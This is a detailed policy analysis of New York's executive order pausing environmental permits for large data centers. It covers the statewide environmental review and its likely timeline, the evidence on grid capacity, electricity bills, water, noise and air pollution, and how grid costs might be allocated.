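An application to fill a wetland may describe only a large industrial building, and the company filing it may have been set up for that one project. If DEC couldn't ask what the building was for, it might process the permit without finding out, and a developer could avoid the pause by leaving the words "data center" out of the application.

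But the question only helps DEC find projects that the definition already covers, and the order's text gives DEC the power to ask it. The question is also broader than the pause, so the owner of a 30 MW center, or of a large one renewing an operating permit, might have to answer yes and still be free to proceed. This evidence shows that the order is harder to evade than it looks, but it doesn't support Anderson Kill's larger claim.

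A data center may depend on a new substation or power line that a utility builds on someone else's land, and that work may need its own DEC permit. Davis Polk describes the pause as covering permits "for" the construction or expansion of a data center, which suggests the center itself. Greenberg Traurig and Cullen and Dykman write "related to" and "relating to", which could also include the substation or power line. If DEC adopted the broader reading, the order would delay utilities and other companies that have no data center. A utility planning such a line should ask DEC which reading it uses, particularly if the line would also serve other customers.

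## How the statewide review works and when the pause ends

A developer can do nothing at DEC to release an application that is on hold. The pause ends for all developers at once, when DPS submits the final GEIS and its findings statement. By early December 2026, almost five months after Hochul signed the order, the state had published only a draft outline of the GEIS.

### The steps

Thompson Hine say that the order gave DPS 60 days, until September 12, to start a proceeding on the effects of large data centers. DPS did not have to start from scratch, because the order told it to use Case 26-E-0045, the proceeding on large grid connections that the PSC had opened in February. From there the review runs as follows:

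1. The PSC decides whether the proposal could significantly affect the environment. If so, it issues a "positive declaration", and someone must then write an impact statement.
2. The PSC publishes a draft scope, which lists what the study will examine. It takes comments and adopts a final scope.
3. DPS prepares a draft GEIS.
4. The public comments on the draft, and DPS holds a hearing.
5. DPS responds to the comments and issues the final GEIS.
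6. DPS submits the findings statement, and DEC can start processing the held applications again.

The PSC issued the positive declaration and adopted the draft scope on September 17, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com in *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). That was five days after the 60-day mark, but the case was already open, so DPS probably did not miss its deadline.

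The PSC first gave the public until October 20 to comment. On October 16, Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked it to extend the comment period to 120 days and hold five public hearings, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). The new deadline was November 4, about two weeks after the original, according to the environmental group NRDC's appeal for letters, *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*.

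A 120-day period would have lasted until mid-January and left six months of the promised year for everything else. Krueger and Kelles had sponsored the three-year bill, so they probably would not have minded a longer pause much, though developers with frozen applications would have.

On October 28, as part of its proceeding, the PSC held a technical conference on how to power large new customers. Earthjustice's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) complains that the presenters assumed fossil fuels would supply data centers until 2035 or 2040. On November 16, the group asked the PSC for a second conference, on renewable power.

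No final scope or draft GEIS had come to light by early December. *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) still described the draft scope on December 1, and so did Earthjustice three days later. DPS was therefore still on the second step with about 40 percent of the year gone.

### What the study must cover

According to BTW Media's *New York pauses large data centre permits amid grid strain*, the study must examine energy demand, water use, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. These are places the state has identified as unusually burdened by pollution, poor health or climate risk.

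The draft scope adds other subjects to those five, including floodplains, wildlife, farmland, historic sites, traffic, odor and lighting. The PSC also plans to separate the effects of construction from those of operation, compare alternatives, and identify harms that cannot be avoided or reduced.

So the length of the list is not the problem, though some critics overlook this. The PSC announced in September that its study would evaluate the effects of both building and running data centers, as FingerLakes1.com reported in *Who pays for AI?* (2026). NRDC, however, says in its model letter to the PSC that the plan leaves out these effects.

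A better objection is that the PSC has named subjects without saying how it will study them. In *Control data center buildout before it controls us*, Weiser, a Tompkins County legislator who coordinates an anti-fossil-fuel group, called the draft a "laundry list of topics" and pointed out that it doesn't specify what data DPS must collect, which methods it must use, or how bad an effect has to be to count as significant. In several places the draft provides only that DPS "may" look at something, including the combined effects of several projects. New York City, which has less reason than the advocacy groups to oppose data centers outright, also asked for a proper assessment of combined and indirect effects, according to Earthjustice.

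### The dispute over "no action"

Environmental reviews usually compare a proposal with what would happen if the agency did nothing. The PSC has framed its proposal partly as a set of reforms to grid connections, so in the draft's "no action" scenario, companies keep building data centers without those reforms. Earthjustice and 23 other groups want a baseline with no new or expanded data centers.

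The choice of baseline could change what the study appears to find. Suppose new data centers would emit 100 tons of some pollutant a year without the reforms and 80 tons with them. The study would show a 20-ton reduction against the PSC's baseline, but an 80-ton increase against the groups' baseline. Both figures are correct, but a town board would draw very different conclusions from them.

The groups have the better argument. Hochul justified the pause by citing the harms of data centers, and a study can't measure those harms if its baseline already includes them. The PSC's baseline is still useful for judging the reforms, and DPS could report results against both baselines with little extra work.

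The groups also asked the PSC to consider a mandatory state permit for every new or expanding data center, because even very large centers can sometimes avoid needing a state permit. If the final scope omits this proposal, the review could end without addressing one of the main gaps in the pause.

### Is it really a one-year pause?

Hochul's office promised a pause of "up to one year" in its press release. Foley & Lardner read the order as having no fixed deadline, and Phillips Lytle agree that it sets no date for DPS to submit the final GEIS and findings. They warned on the day of the signing that this mismatch would create uncertainty for developers.

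The law firms' reading should prevail because DEC has to follow the order, not the press release. "Up to one year" is best understood as a forecast. The pause ends when DPS finishes, whether that is before or after July 14, 2027.

Earlier statewide reviews in New York have varied enormously in length:

- In 2014, DPS studied a plan to change how utilities operate and earn money, called Reforming the Energy Vision. The PSC opened that case in April, a draft GEIS followed in October, and the final version came out in February 2015, ten months after the start.
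- On October 2, 2024, DPS announced a positive declaration and a draft scope for new rules on siting renewable energy projects and power lines, according to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Matter of the Rules and Regulations for the Environmental Review* (2024). The PSC adopted the rules on February 12, 2026, as McManus (2026), in *NYPSC Adopts New Regulations for Siting Renewable Energy and Electric Transmission Facilities*, reports. That took 16 months.
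- In July 2008, Governor David Paterson ordered DEC to update its generic study of gas drilling to cover high-volume fracking. DEC issued its findings in June 2015, nearly seven years later. It approved no such wells in the meantime, and the findings banned them.

The siting rules are probably the closest match, because the same department started from the same kind of document. The same sixteen months, counted from September 17, 2026, would end in mid-January 2028. That estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because the PSC had to write and adopt regulations after the environmental work, and the data center pause will not have to wait for regulations. The 2014 review shows that DPS can move quickly, but that policy had few direct effects on any particular lake or neighborhood. The fracking case is the warning for developers, because that pause on permits also depended on an open-ended study.

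State rules require at least 30 days for public comment on the draft statement and at least ten days between the final statement and the findings. To finish by July 14, 2027, DPS would have to publish the draft by about the end of April, even if it answers the comments in six weeks, which would be fast for a subject this contested.

In early December that left less than five months, and the PSC still had to adopt a final scope before DPS could finish the draft. Finishing in one year is therefore possible but tight, and the second half of 2027 looks more likely. If no draft GEIS is out by May, the state will probably miss the governor's target.

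### If the review runs late

DEC would keep holding the applications. Hochul could amend or withdraw the order at any time, so she could still keep her one-year promise by ending the pause before the study was finished. But DEC would then be issuing permits without the information she said the state needed.

A developer could also sue. Thompson Hine lists the limits of a governor's authority among the order's legal weak points. DEC's deadlines for deciding on permits are set by statute, and a governor can't ordinarily change a statute by executive order. That argument would probably be more persuasive in the second year of a pause described as temporary than in its second month.

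However, DPS has a reason not to rush, because opponents of data centers can also sue, and New York courts can annul an environmental review if the agency failed to take a "hard look" at the likely effects. New York City used that phrase in its comments. It is unclear whether the pause would resume if a court annulled the GEIS.

Even if DPS finishes on time, permits could take months longer. If it submits the findings on July 14, 2027, and DEC's ordinary deadlines restart that day, DEC would have until July 29 to decide whether an application was complete, and normally another 90 days, until October 27, to approve or reject it. DEC could take longer if it held a hearing or found something missing, and many applicants would be waiting at once.

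The Act could delay projects further. Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026) interpreted an op-ed Hochul published on December 4 as an indication that she would sign the Act. If she signed it unchanged at the end of December, the Act's own one-year freeze would last until the end of 2027, and a 60 MW project might have to wait for the freeze to end even after DPS had finished.

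### How to comment

The comment period on the draft scope is over, and the next formal chance to comment will come when DPS publishes the draft GEIS. Hodgson Russ tells clients that DPS must then hold a public hearing and accept comments. Anyone can follow the review in the PSC's online records under Case 26-E-0045, and comments should include that number. People can write before the draft appears, but DPS may not feel obliged to answer them.

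Few residents are likely to come across the case, because its official title refers to "large load interconnection". Krueger said that if you ask average New Yorkers whether they know they can comment, "they'll look at you like you have three heads".

According to the legislators' press release, DPS cannot study anything the final scope leaves out. Kelles said more cautiously that such questions "may never receive the scrutiny they deserve". Either way, residents who plan to comment later have good reason to check the final scope as soon as it appears and complain promptly if a subject is missing.

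A useful comment gives DPS something specific to do. The Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association asked for a study of water consumption, stormwater, wastewater, water temperature and effects on fish, according to *Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers’ effects* (2026). It also pointed to the Greenidge plant in Dresden, where the owner has proposed AI computing.

A resident worried about a lake could ask how much two data centers on the same shore would warm the water in August, name the temperature at which local fish suffer, and attach any measurements they have. That gives DPS something to investigate, which a comment like "Data centers will ruin our lake" does not. Once the draft GEIS is out, the most effective comments will probably identify a particular assumption, explain why it is wrong and offer a better number. Hundreds of copies of a form letter can show that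 people care, but they raise only one point.

Developers have at least as much reason to take part. Under the state's rule on generic statements, a later project may need no further SEQRA review if it meets the conditions set in the GEIS. Developers could help shape those conditions by submitting measured water use from a working closed-loop system or test results from their generators, but they probably won't change them by saying only that the pause is bad for business.

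### DEC's study of water rules

Unlike the DPS study, DEC's report on the state's water withdrawal rules has a fixed deadline of July 14, 2027. No public record of DEC's progress had been found by early December, but with seven months left, that doesn't show that DEC is behind.

The pause doesn't depend on DEC's report. If DPS finishes first, DEC will resume deciding on water permits before it has said whether its rules are adequate. The report will also contain only recommendations, so if DEC concludes that it needs stricter rules, it will still have to write them, and some projects could get permits under the old ones in the meantime. DPS could reduce that risk by using DEC's work in the GEIS, which is one reason the critics' demand for a clear DEC role is sensible.

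### The September announcement

On September 21, Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, reported that the governor had announced transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators. This is probably a mistake. The article's web address refers to the RAISE Act, a different New York law, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Those duties closely match the ones in the article.

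Most likely, Hochul announced something about the RAISE Act and Commercial Observer, the real estate publication that ran the story, confused AI developers with data center developers. No known statement from her office confirms new reporting rules for data centers. A company that builds advanced AI models and runs data centers may have duties under the RAISE Act, but only because of its models. A company that only rents out server space should ask the state before spending money to comply.

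## How well the evidence supports the governor's reasons

In a written statement quoted in ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul signs executive order pausing new AI data centers* (2026), Hochul justified the pause by citing data centers' threat to utility bills and natural resources and the uncertainty they create. At the signing, Leib reported, she added that they were "truly threatening to outpace our grid's capacity", and according to WAMC she also mentioned noise and the water supply. News reports of her remarks include no measurements for these claims. The grid argument is the best supported, although the number usually quoted for it is weak evidence.

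### The grid

Data centers probably account for most, but not all, of the nearly 12 GW of load requests in NYISO's queue in May. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, describes all of them as "data center load requests" and says more than 8 GW arrived in 2025. The New York Public Service Commission's *Interconnection Reforms for Large Loads* (2026), the order that opened its proceeding, gives almost the same totals for February, but for large power users of every kind. The queue also includes chip factories, hydrogen plants and other manufacturing, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026).

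The bigger problem is that a request is not a forecast, and NYISO's published figures for the two have moved very differently. The table uses a 2025 NYISO summary, *Power Trends 2026*, and an account of NYISO's draft reliability assessment in *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency to New York’s power* (2026).

| Date of queue count | Projects | Power requested | What NYISO expected to be running |
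|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 29 | 6,055 MW | 2,500 to 4,000 MW by 2035 |
| May 2026 | 51 | 12,670 MW | up to about 2,880 MW by 2040 |
| September 2026 | 53 | over 14,000 MW | about 2,700 MW by 2036 |

Requests more than doubled in 14 months, while NYISO's forecast barely changed. If every project in the May queue were built and ran at full power during the peak hour, the state's 2025 peak of 31,405 MW would rise by 40 percent. Under NYISO's forecast, it would rise by about 9 percent.

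Connection queues list more projects than get built because requesting a connection costs far less than building. A company can apply in several places and build in one, or apply before it has a customer. The PSC has raised the problem of speculative and duplicate requests, as the solar trade group NYSEIA notes in its comments on the proceeding. Of the 51 projects in the queue in May, only one was under construction. Power plants show the same pattern. Since 2019, 106 clean energy projects (about 14,300 MW) have completed NYISO's connection process, and 14 of them (4,561 MW) are under construction.

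In New York, only about 500 MW of large loads entered service in the past decade, most of it for cryptocurrency mining, according to NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026). (The MMU is the market monitoring unit, which reviews how well NYISO's markets work.) Developers requested 16 times as much in 2025 alone. But most of the past decade came before the AI boom, so it is also a poor guide to future construction. The monitor concludes that NYISO has no way to predict how many projects will be built.

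The queue also leaves out some projects. A site that connects to local lines has to enter the queue only if it needs more than 80 MW, so a 60 MW data center could be large enough to fall under Hochul's order but not be counted in the 12 GW.

So is the grid actually short of power? In summer 2026 it was close. According to Oil & Energy's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading Into Summer* (2026), NYISO had 34,615 MW available for a forecast peak of 31,578 MW, and it must keep another 2,620 MW in reserve:

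- 34,615 − 31,578 − 2,620 = 417 MW to spare

The grid's margin was the smallest in recent history, and eight or nine data centers of 50 MW would use it up. But data centers did little to shrink it. NYISO reports that since 2019, power plants totaling 4.4 GW have shut down and only 2.9 GW of new capacity has replaced them. The large loads added over a decade equal less than 2 percent of peak demand.

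The longer-term forecast supports Hochul's case more strongly. On November 18, four months after she signed the order, NYISO projected the first statewide power shortfall in its history (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). The projected gap starts at 225 MW in 2033 and exceeds 1,850 MW by 2036. Earlier shortfalls had mostly been confined to the New York City area (Post-Journal, 2026, *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time*).

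About 1,700 MW of the demand in NYISO's 2036 baseline comes from computing facilities. Subtracting it would shrink the 1,850 MW shortfall to roughly 150 MW. This is a rough estimate, because reliability models don't work by simple subtraction, but it suggests that new data centers could turn a small statewide shortfall into a serious one.

The same calculation also applies to other causes of the shortfall. In its preliminary assumptions, NYISO (2026) treated about 5,400 MW of gas-fired generation, three times the computing demand, as unavailable at the winter peak because heating customers have first claim on the gas. It also assumed that 517 MW of small state-owned plants would retire and that neighboring grids would provide less emergency help. It would be wrong to say that data centers cause the shortfall when several other changes would each close much of it.

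They have even less to do with the shortfalls downstate, which begin a year earlier. New York City is projected to be 400 MW short in 2032, and the Lower Hudson Valley 130 MW short. Both gaps come largely from limits on moving power into those areas. Developers are proposing most of the new large loads upstate, and stopping those projects would do little for downstate supply if the lines between the two regions are already full.

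The 225 MW statewide gap projected for 2033 could also disappear. In 2024, NYISO found that New York City would be 97 MW short by 2034. The following May, it cut its forecast of the city's demand by 200 MW, which eliminated the shortfall, according to the NYSRC (2026), the council that sets the state's reliability rules. The statewide gap is less than 1 percent of peak demand, so a similar revision could eliminate it. A revision is much less likely to eliminate the 2036 gap.

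The size of the grid shortfall also depends heavily on when data centers use power. *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* (2026) describes NYISO modeling in which the shortfall would be considerably smaller if new data centers could cut their use when the grid was under most strain. Some can do this by shifting work to another hour or running on batteries. But the NYISO MMU found that most of the large loads in the queue have told NYISO they don't intend to be flexible at peak times or to build their own generation.

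The best argument for stopping permits in 2026 because of a shortfall in 2033 is that developers can finish a large data center before anyone can build the power plants and lines to serve it. By the time a shortage is certain, the buildings causing it may already be running. The market monitor adds that no formal process exists for warning state and local authorities when a new load would undermine reliability. These are good reasons to have rules before the projects arrive, but weaker reasons for a blanket pause, since new connection rules could address the same danger without holding up wetland permits.

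Hochul was therefore right that data centers' demand for power could outgrow the grid's supply in the 2030s, though it would have been wrong to blame them for the grid's condition in 2026. Nobody yet knows how many will be built or how many will agree to use less power on the days when the grid is most strained, and those numbers matter more than the size of the queue to connect to the grid.

### Household bills

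"I refuse to let those costs be passed on to New Yorkers," Hochul said at the signing. New Yorkers were already paying 56 percent more per kilowatt-hour than the national average in April 2026, according to figures from the Empire Center, a think tank, that Leib cites. Large data centers can't be the main reason, because New York has so few of them. NYISO says the closure of old, dirty power plants under a 2019 state rule noticeably raised costs in peak periods. Support for Hochul's claim therefore has to come from evidence about how new data centers would affect costs.

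In principle, large data centers could raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. It must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours using existing lines, the charge falls to 8 cents for everyone. But if the utility has to spend an extra $40 million a year on new equipment to serve the data center, and spreads that cost over all its customers, the charge rises to 11.2 cents.

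When the PSC opened its proceeding in February, it wrote that if large new customers encourage economic development, "there is the potential for all customers to benefit". NYISO, however, warned that poorly coordinated growth could force the grid to rely on more expensive power plants and raise costs statewide.

The strongest evidence of a rise comes from PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia. PJM holds auctions that set what power plants are paid in advance for promising to be available, and customers bear the cost. In 2025 PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated one auction without existing or forecast data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to them. The calculation's weakness is that it keeps the supply of power plants unchanged, though without data centers some owners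 might have closed plants or built fewer. Accounting for this would probably still leave a large part of the increase attributed to data centers.

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser and colleagues, 2025), a national study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found the opposite. From 2019 to 2024, states where demand grew faster tended to see smaller price increases, or even declines after inflation. On average, 10 percent more demand went with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. This is a correlation across whole states, and cheap power may itself attract data centers. Adding big customers on low rates can also bring down the average price without any household paying less.

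The two findings can both be true because the effect of a new customer depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. A new customer helps pay for existing plants and lines when there is capacity to spare, but bids up the price of power for everyone when there is little. Much of the growth in the Berkeley study happened while spare capacity was available, whereas the PJM auction was held when supply was tight. New York, with 417 MW to spare in summer 2026, looks more like PJM, so new data centers seem more likely to raise power prices than lower them unless new supply arrives with them.

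The likely size of the rise is much less clear. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission, JLARC, reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the rates then in force divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers. It also projected that growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill at Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, by 2040. That projection assumes far more data center growth than NYISO expects in New York, so the figure can't be applied directly there.

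New York has some direct evidence from bitcoin mines. Plattsburgh, a small city near the Canadian border, buys a fixed amount of cheap hydropower and has to pay market prices for anything above it. In January 2018, two mining companies helped push the city over its limit, and the average household's monthly bill rose by nearly $10, the PSC found. *When Cryptomining Comes to Town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2021) uses swings in the price of bitcoin to estimate that mining cost households and small businesses across upstate New York more than $200 million a year in higher bills.

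Large computing loads have raised New Yorkers' bills in these cases, but the cases don't show how an AI data center would affect bills for National Grid or Con Edison customers. Plattsburgh was unusually vulnerable because it had a fixed allotment of cheap power. Most New Yorkers buy from much larger utilities, which can spread a cost increase over many more customers.

The two kinds of cost also differ in how easily the state can deal with them. Charging a data center for the substation it needs is fairly simple, but shielding households when the data center raises the market price of power is much harder, as NYSEIA points out. NYSEIA's proposed answer is solar panels and batteries, which its members sell, but the distinction is sound. Hochul's fears about bills could therefore be justified even if the state keeps a promise that data centers will pay for their own connections.

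The governor's argument about bills is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. DPS has not yet published an estimate for New York. The most useful estimate would separate the effect on market prices from the cost of new equipment.

### Water

Evidence from some places supports Hochul's claim that data centers deplete water, but evidence from others gives it very little support, because the effect depends heavily on how a site is cooled and where its water comes from.

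Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 355 million gallons of water in 2021, according to figures the city released the following year. That was more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied. In Virginia, JLARC found that most data centers used about as much water as a large office building or less, while a few used far more. The Virginia finding is more representative because it covers a whole industry rather than one well-known case, but a town could still get one of the few data centers that use far more.

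No comparable measurements exist for the largest AI data centers in New York, because hardly any are operating. The closest available figure is for the data center planned in Lansing, whose opponents cite use of 700,000 gallons of water a day in hot weather. That is in the same range as the average at The Dalles.

The effect of a data center's water use depends on where the water comes from. If the Lansing project drew 700,000 gallons every day, it would use about 256 million gallons a year. Cayuga Lake, which Lansing borders, holds more than two trillion gallons, so the project would take roughly a hundredth of 1 percent of the lake's volume. A village drawing on a few wells might not be able to supply that much. For a big lake, the more serious questions are how warm the returned water is, what it contains, and what the intake pipe does to fish.

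New York evidence on heat comes from the Greenidge plant on Seneca Lake, which burns gas to power bitcoin mining. Its state permit has allowed it to take in up to 139 million gallons of water a day and return most of it, in summer at temperatures as high as 108 degrees Fahrenheit. These are legal limits, not measurements of its actual discharges. The water cools the power plant rather than the computers, so the evidence is relevant to data centers that would generate their own electricity. A developer who built a power plant to avoid straining the grid could create a water problem.

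"Depleted" is therefore too strong for New York as a whole, which has more water than most states with large data center industries. It could be accurate for a particular aquifer or municipal system in a dry August. DEC's review of the withdrawal rules should help if it covers peak daily use in each watershed, which annual statewide totals don't show.

### Noise and air pollution

Data center noise is real, but measurements of it are limited. JLARC found that Virginia's data centers were generally not loud enough to damage hearing or, in most cases, to break local noise rules, but some neighbors told the commission that the constant hum harmed their well-being. Both findings can be true because noise rules usually set a maximum loudness, and a constant low hum can keep someone awake without reaching it.

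New York's experience with noise is again mostly from bitcoin mines. Many mines use rows of exposed fans, while a large data center usually has heavier walls and different cooling equipment, so the mines are probably louder than a well-built data center would be. But a 300 MW site needs much more cooling than most mines, which would tend to make it louder.

Noise also fades with distance, so the same building could be a nuisance 300 feet from a bedroom and inaudible a mile away. This makes it the weakest of Hochul's reasons for a *statewide* pause. A town can deal with noise through setbacks, sound walls and limits at the property line, and it needs expert help with those more than it needs DEC to stop issuing permits. DPS could help by measuring noise at night near large operating sites, including the low frequencies that ordinary readings tend to underweight.

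Hochul said less about air pollution, although the order requires DPS to study it. A data center can pollute directly through its generators or indirectly by making power plants run more.

JLARC concluded that Virginia's data centers rarely ran their backup generators and that existing rules largely controlled the direct harm. That finding may not hold if grid shortages become common. Diesel generators are a minor source of pollution when they run for only a few hours of testing a year, but they could run for days during a cold spell or heat wave. The findings on backup generators also don't apply to a gas plant built on the site to run all year.

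New York has better measurements of indirect pollution. NYISO found that during a three-day heat wave in June 2025, old gas turbines produced about 2.5 percent of the energy from New York City's power plants but 28 percent of their nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Newer plants could have cut those emissions by more than 85 percent. Extra demand at hours when the old turbines are needed can therefore do much more damage than its share of total electricity would suggest.

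NYISO measured pollution from old power plants and did not attribute it to data centers. Most of the proposed data centers are upstate, while New York City's old turbines keep running mainly because of local shortages. An upstate data center would more likely increase the output of upstate plants, and its effect on pollution would depend on which plants ran more. New data centers also make the state's renewable energy targets harder to reach, since each additional megawatt-hour of demand needs another megawatt-hour of clean supply.

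### Uncertainty for communities

This is the hardest of Hochul's reasons to test, because she didn't say what New Yorkers were uncertain about. If she meant that nobody can tell which proposed projects will be built, the evidence solidly supports her. A town may spend months reviewing a data center that the developer never builds. Worse, if a utility builds a substation for a customer who then cancels, other customers may have to pay for it.

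The NYISO MMU says doubtful projects also make planning difficult for the grid operator. If NYISO leaves them out of its plans, it may find out too late that the state needed more power. If it includes them, it may pay to keep old plants open or buy new supply for customers who never arrive, and those costs end up on everyone's bills.

The uncertainty can continue after a project is running. A bitcoin mine might win approval because it promises to switch off at peak times, then convert to AI computing that has to run around the clock. The monitor says it is unclear whether the mine would then have to undergo a new reliability study. The Finger Lakes mine could become a test case, since its owner wants to convert it.

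A pause can help with this only if it produces rules that separate serious projects from speculative ones, such as larger deposits, proof that the developer controls the land, and binding promises to cut power use. The studies of water and noise won't produce such rules. In the meantime, the order adds some uncertainty, because a town that expects tax revenue from a data center, or dreads its arrival, cannot know when DEC will resume permit decisions.

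## Who would pay for the grid

Hochul has promised that data centers will cover the costs they create, but no new rule requiring this was publicly known by early December 2026. Under existing New York rules, large customers pay part of the cost of connecting to the grid. The PSC is still working out how to handle the remaining costs in a case it opened five months before the order.

### How the cost reaches other customers

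A 300 MW data center needs more power than neighborhood lines can carry, so the utility may have to build a substation and strengthen the high-voltage lines that lead to it. A utility normally recovers this spending over decades through its rates. If the data center's payments don't cover the cost, other customers pay the rest through their rates.

Nobody knows the exact cost of a grid upgrade in advance. After an impact study, the customer can move on to more detailed studies and then sign an agreement with the company that owns the lines (NYISO, 2026). National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* describes the utility's cost estimates as non-binding, with a margin of 30 percent above and 15 percent below. An upgrade estimated at $300 million could therefore cost between $255 million and $390 million. Unless the agreement makes the customer pay the actual cost, other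 customers could have to cover part of an overrun.

The price of generating capacity is harder to contain, because extra demand can raise it for everyone, as the PJM auction suggests. A data center could therefore pay its own bill in full and still increase other customers' bills. As a hypothetical example, suppose existing customers need 30,000 MW at $60 per kilowatt a year, or $1.8 billion in total. If new data centers add 1,000 MW and the price rises to $66, the data centers pay $66 million for their own share, but existing customers pay $1.98 billion, which is $180 million more than before.

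The remaining risk is a stranded asset, equipment that other customers must finish paying for because the customer it was built for left early or never arrived.

### What New York already requires

Under the state's "beneficiary pays" principle, a new customer pays for the grid upgrades that directly benefit it. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), which opened the case, cites a 2010 decision about Con Edison as an example. State regulations also make customers pay to install new facilities, including upgrades the utility identifies while studying their connection. A utility must serve any building within 100 feet of its electric line once the owner applies and pays. The commission can make owners of more distant buildings pay for materials and installation.

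So a developer in New York can already expect to pay for a substation. But much depends on how "directly" is interpreted. If a utility strengthens a line for a data center, power may also become more reliable for a nearby town, and the data center's lawyers could reasonably argue that the town's customers should share the cost.

If the first data center in an area pays for a large substation, the next one might use the spare capacity without paying for it. In 2021 the PSC dealt with a similar problem among small power projects, such as solar farms, by spreading the cost of an upgrade over every project that benefits from it. The commissioners see that scheme as a starting point for dividing costs among large customers.

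New York also has a precedent for charging computing loads separately. After bitcoin miners pushed up bills in Plattsburgh in early 2018, the PSC let upstate municipal utilities charge "high density load" customers a special rate, to protect other customers from the cost of the extra power. It approved the rate that March, so the state can act quickly. That case was simpler, though, because it was easy to see what the utilities spent beyond their hydropower allotment. It's much harder to work out how much of a statewide price increase a particular data center caused.

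The state sometimes deliberately departs from the beneficiary-pays principle. In November 2025, Hochul announced POWER UP, a $300 million program to install electrical equipment at industrial sites before businesses move in. If no business comes, the public will have paid for equipment that no one uses.

### The PSC's case

The PSC opened Case 26-E-0045 on February 12, 2026. Its objectives include faster and more predictable connections, reliable service, and making data centers "bear the cost they impose on the electric system". The commissioners asked the public eight questions:

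1. How can the state forecast and verify large customers' demand before planning for it?
2. What technology would improve cost estimates and shorten development?
3. What requirements would keep the grid reliable, protect other customers and meet the state's climate goals?
4. Should large customers provide services such as cutting demand, storing energy or generating power on site?
5. How should the state divide costs so that data centers bear their own?
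6. How can it make the connection process more transparent?
7. What rules would let nearby buildings use the waste heat?
8. What else would stop data centers from raising other customers' costs or harming reliability and climate goals?

The fifth question is the central one, but answering the first could save more money, because a utility that recognizes a speculative project early doesn't build anything for it.

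The commissioners are considering long-term contracts and special charges for data centers, as well as requirements to provide generation or storage or to cut power use on request. They may treat a data center differently from a factory that uses just as much electricity, on the grounds that data centers often bring fewer jobs. They also raised the possibility of requiring large new customers to go beyond covering their own costs and lower everyone else's rates. The PSC still has to decide what counts as a "large load", so the order's 50 MW threshold may not apply to electricity charges.

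Written comments closed on May 13, and DPS held the required technical conference in October. *NYPSC Institutes Proceeding on Large-Load Interconnection Reform* (McManus, 2026) lists the next step as a white paper with recommendations, due by February 12, 2027. The PSC's secretary can extend that deadline. The public can then comment on the white paper, so new charges are unlikely before spring 2027 and could easily come later.

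The environmental study's draft scope covers possible changes to the rules for dividing costs, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs*, so the PSC will probably want to finish the study before it adopts any changes. But the permit pause ends when DPS submits its findings, whether or not the PSC has voted on them, so DEC could start issuing permits again before the cost rules are finished. Large projects take long enough to connect that the PSC might still adopt the rules first, but a developer who signed an agreement in the meantime would have a good argument for keeping the old terms.

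Federal regulators could also force changes. After the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's June decision on connecting data centers, one commissioner warned that the commission would dictate solutions if regional grid operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

### What the order adds

Hochul's order gave DPS 60 days to form a Data Center Interconnection Working Group. According to DLA Piper, the group must consider how "beneficiary pays" should apply to network upgrades and to "resource adequacy", which means having enough power plants to meet demand. Resource adequacy could matter more to households, since the existing connection rules mainly cover wires and equipment.

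DPS could make data centers pay for resource adequacy by requiring them to add new supply. In the invented example above, another 1,000 MW of power plants might have kept the price near $60. RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* describes a version of Hochul's January proposal in which new data centers would have to build clean power and batteries or pay a premium. The premium might have to be steep. To fully compensate the other customers in the invented example, the data centers would have to pay $180 million on top of their own $66 million, for a total of nearly four times the market price, and the state would have to credit the $180 million to the other customers' bills.

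Hochul also told DPS to consider a mechanism to protect customers, potentially a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. Data centers might have to make upfront payments, cut their power use when the grid is strained, support new clean energy and contribute to an insurance pool. DLA Piper's summary gives no amounts or formula.

Upfront payments work best for equipment that one customer needs. BKReader's *NY Puts 1-Year Pause on Data Centers* describes the fund as a way to make data centers invest in the state's aging grid, which could mean paying for repairs that New York needed anyway. That would help households, but it would be hard to justify under "beneficiary pays", and companies would probably challenge it. Texas regulators proposed a non-refundable connection fee in March 2026 but dropped it before adopting their rules in September (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data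 center interconnection*).

Cutting power use at peak times, known as demand response, may be the most valuable of the four for reliability. In NYISO's modeling, it reduced the 2036 statewide shortfall from about 1,850 MW to about 850 MW, according to *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall*. The reduction depends on data centers reliably cutting their use when needed. Since most of the large projects in the queue don't plan to be flexible, DPS would probably have to require flexibility or pay well for it.

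Support for clean energy would ease the shortage only if the new plants could deliver power when the grid needed it. A data center could buy enough solar power to match its annual use and still depend on gas plants on a January evening, though batteries would help for a few hours.

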